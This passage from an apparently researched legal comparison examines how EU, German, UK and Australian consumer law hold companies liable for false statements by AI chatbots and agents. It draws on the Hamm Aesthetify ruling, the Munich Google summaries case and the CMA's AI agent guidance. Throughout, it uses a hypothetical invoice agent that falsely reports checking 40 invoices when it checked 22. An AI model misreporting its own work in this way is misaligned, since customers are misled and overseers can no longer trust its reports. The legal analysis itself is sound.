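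The ruling would help the homeowner in two ways. It confirms that the directive covers what a company tells a customer while performing a contract, which an American enforcer would have to argue partly by analogy. Under it, one transcript alone could also prove a breach, whereas the FTC would probably want evidence of a pattern before it sued.

The transactional decision is the difficult element in the homeowner's case, because paying the builder twice is a decision about the builder's work, not about the agent. In *Trento Sviluppo v AGCM* (2013), the CJEU interpreted "transactional decision" to include any decision directly related to whether to buy a product, and the directive's definition also covers decisions to pay for a service, keep it or exercise a contractual right. An enforcer should therefore rely on what the homeowner would have done about the agent if its message had been accurate,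 such as asking the company to finish the job or refund the fee.

The directive does not protect the shop owner in Dublin, because it defines a consumer as a natural person acting outside any trade or profession. A separate EU directive protects businesses against misleading advertising, but a message to a customer who has already paid is hard to call advertising. Individual countries can go further. Germany's rule on misleading practices also protects "other market participants", though it leaves enforcement mainly to competitors and associations.

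Each country sets its own penalties. Since 2022, however, when authorities in several countries act together against a widespread infringement, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the company's annual turnover in those countries.

### The doctors' chatbot in Hamm

*UPC* did not involve a chatbot, so it leaves open whether a sentence no employee wrote counts as the company's statement. A German appeal court answered that question in May 2026.

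CMS's summary of *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* describes a German case about a chatbot on the website of Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company run by two doctors. In April 2025 a user asked the chatbot whether the doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It said yes and offered an appointment. Neither doctor had qualified as a specialist, and the chatbot also gave them two specialist titles that do not exist. A consumer association sued for an injunction under Germany's unfair competition law.

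Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, by calculating probabilities, so no human decided what it answered. The company also said it could not have foreseen the error, because its contractor had trained the chatbot only on the company's web pages, which never called the two doctors specialists. Finally, it argued that people know chatbots make mistakes and would look at the doctors' profiles, which were accurate.

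The Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected all of this. It treated the chatbot as a technical tool the company used to talk to patients, and relied on an earlier ruling about software that assembled contracts without human involvement. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) compares the decision with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, since both rejected the idea that a chatbot is a third party.

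After the association complained, Aesthetify set the chatbot to answer neutrally whenever a question contained the German word for a specialist, and added a filter to remove the word from its answers. The court took these changes as proof that the company had enough control over what the chatbot said. The company behind the invoice agent has similar control over whether the agent reports a false count. It has less control over claims that can't be checked against the agent's log, but the court's main reasoning required only sufficient influence over the system, not a filter for every possible falsehood.

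The court also quickly dismissed the argument that everyone knows AI makes mistakes. It thought many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's because machines seem less prone to error, and it doubted that the company would have installed a chatbot it expected patients to distrust. The Georgia court in *Walters* gave far more weight to warnings.

Fixing the chatbot did not end the case either. Aesthetify had refused to sign an undertaking that would have made it pay a penalty for any repetition, so the court presumed that the risk of repetition remained. It granted the injunction, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. In *Chrysler*, by contrast, the FTC's order was narrowed partly because the violations had stopped.

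It probably matters little that the false titles were about the company's staff and could attract new patients, while the invoice agent's message is about work for an existing customer. The German statute expressly covers conduct connected with performing a contract. A more serious weakness is that the decision was not final as of June 2026. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice and left open whether a company is liable when a user provokes the false answer with a leading question.

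### Google's AI summaries

A Munich court, LG München I (2026), reached a similar result against Google on 28 May. When users searched for a publisher's name with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, an AI summary described the publisher as known for dishonest practices. It had confused two Munich publishers with unrelated companies.

Google argued that it was only presenting other people's information, and that users knew they had to check AI output against the links. The court replied that the summary made connections that none of the linked pages made, and that only Google could influence the algorithms that produced it. Google therefore could not use the liability protections for hosts and search engines, which are EU law's rough equivalent of Section 230. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link. The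 same could be said of an invoice checker if customers had to open every invoice.

This case supports the homeowner less than the Hamm decision does, because it rests on a company's right to protect its reputation rather than on consumer law. Google said it would appeal (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*).

In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) sees German courts converging on the view that a company is responsible for what its generative system says. But on 1 June a Berlin court found that Google had not itself used a perfume maker's trademarks when its AI summaries pointed people to cheaper imitations, according to SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026). Those summaries stayed close to the search results and gave a supporting link for each statement. The homeowner's case is stronger on this point, because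 the agent's statement that it had opened 40 bills did not come from an outside source.

In Germany, an accounting firm that offered the agent under its own name would find it hard to blame the developer. The Hamm court also held Aesthetify responsible for its IT contractor, under a provision that makes a business responsible for the actions of those it engages. The Federal Court of Justice has considered the same provision in a case about advertisements that Google designed at its own discretion from a seller's product data. It overturned two lower courts' findings that the seller was not liable and sent the case back, according to *Trust is not enough*.

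American law may be moving in the same direction through legislation. DLA Piper found no comparable US decision, but notes that California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, stops defendants in civil suits from arguing that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm". Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

### The United Kingdom

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 replaced the regulations that had put the EU directive into British law. Its test for a misleading action is much the same, so a homeowner in Leeds would have a similar case to one in Dublin. The shop owner in Leeds would again have to rely on other law, mainly contract and negligence.

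The larger change in enforcement is that the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can now decide whether a company has breached consumer law, which used to require a court, and can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Ashurst's *Free agent?* says this power extends to misleading practices involving AI agents. Pinsent Masons dates the new regime to April 2025. The FTC, by contrast, usually can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. Because the British maximum depends on turnover and not on the number of false messages, it also avoids the dispute over counting violations that matters so much in California.

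The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026) tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied it. It says they should test agents before using them, have people review the results regularly, and act quickly when something goes wrong. The CMA also warns that it may order a company to compensate customers. The FTC has found compensation much harder to obtain since *AMG*.

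In one of the CMA's examples, which is close to the invoice agent, a business uses an agent to find customers the cheapest deals. The CMA says the business should prominently disclose how much of the market the agent looked at, what data it searched and any limits on the results. The business would plainly fall short of this if its agent compared 22 deals and reported comparing 40, or recommended a deal without mentioning how few it had examined. The FTC's draft statement contains no comparable advice about disclosing how much work an agent did.

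The CMA's guidance is not legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* points out, and no British court appears to have applied the Act to an agent's false report. Cooley's *AI Agents and Consumer Law* (2026) reads the guidance as placing responsibility on the business that deploys the agent and not on the model's developer. That goes a little further than the text, which says that the deployer can't escape liability by blaming its supplier but does not rule out liability for the supplier.

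### Australia

Section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law prohibits conduct in trade or commerce that is misleading or deceptive, or likely to be. It does not require intent, and the victim does not have to be a consumer, despite the statute's name. The shop owner in Sydney could sue the company directly for the $3,000.

Businesses also bring claims under the section. Mondaq's *NSW Court of Appeal clarifies misleading or deceptive conduct* describes a claim by a ceramics manufacturer against its gas supplier. The claim failed on appeal because the court found that the supplier had not misled the manufacturer. The regulator also brings cases over sales to businesses. *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Beacon Products Pty Limited* (2026) concerned sellers of cleaning products and printer ink for commercial use, whose representatives "confirmed" orders that customers had never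 placed.

No Australian court appears to have ruled on a false statement by a language model. The best-known decision on misleading automated output is *ACCC v Trivago* (2020). The Federal Court found that the hotel comparison site had misled users by highlighting offers as the best deals when its algorithm gave significant weight to how much booking sites paid. The court later fined Trivago A$44.7 million. The case shows that a company can engage in misleading conduct through an algorithm's output, but the agent's false count differs from Trivago's ranking because nobody designed it.

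A pending dispute, *Weir v Telstra (No 2)* (2026), is closer to a false report of completed work. The telephone company allegedly told a customer it had thoroughly investigated complaints about blank text messages when it had not. According to Sprintlaw, the court has so far ruled only on procedure, refusing to hold a jury trial or to separate liability from damages. If the claim succeeds, it would support treating a false "I checked all 40 invoices" as misleading conduct, though it would not settle whether software's words count as the company's.

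The Australian Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2025) concluded that the existing law is generally well adapted to AI and protects customers as well as EU and British law do, or better in some respects. Clayton Utz's *Fitness for purpose in a different sense* takes the review to mean that the ban on misleading conduct already extends to AI systems. Corrs' *AI washing and cyber washing* says that a business could breach the law if its chatbot hallucinated. The FTC's draft, by comparison, would excuse most hallucinations.

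Australian law gives an enforcer less scope to argue unfairness instead of deception. In October 2025, the Treasury still listed a ban on unfair trading practices among possible reforms. Breaching section 18 carries no fine, so a regulator seeking a penalty would have to use the separate ban on false representations about goods or services. Corrs gives the maximum penalties for breaching that ban as A$50 million, three times the benefit gained, or 30% of adjusted turnover during the breach.

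### The four systems compared

The shop owner would be best placed in Australia, where a misled business can sue for its own loss. Britain looks strongest for the homeowner, because its regulator can impose a large fine without going to court and has already told companies that they are responsible for their AI agents as they would be for employees.

| System | Proof of intent | Whether the shop owner is protected | Who answers for the agent's message | Maximum penalty |
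|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (Section 5) | Not required | Probably, but only the FTC can bring the case | Untested for a language model's report of its own work | Usually none for a first violation |
| EU, with Germany as the example | Not required | Not by the directive, though the German rule also covers businesses | The company operating the chatbot, under the Hamm ruling, which was not final in June 2026 | €250,000 for each breach of a German injunction, and at least 4% of turnover in joint cross-border cases |
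| United Kingdom | Not required | Not by the 2024 Act | The business using the agent, under non-binding guidance | 10% of worldwide turnover |
| Australia | Not required | Yes, and it can sue | Untested for a language model | None under section 18. For false representations, A$50 million, three times the benefit, or 30% of adjusted turnover |
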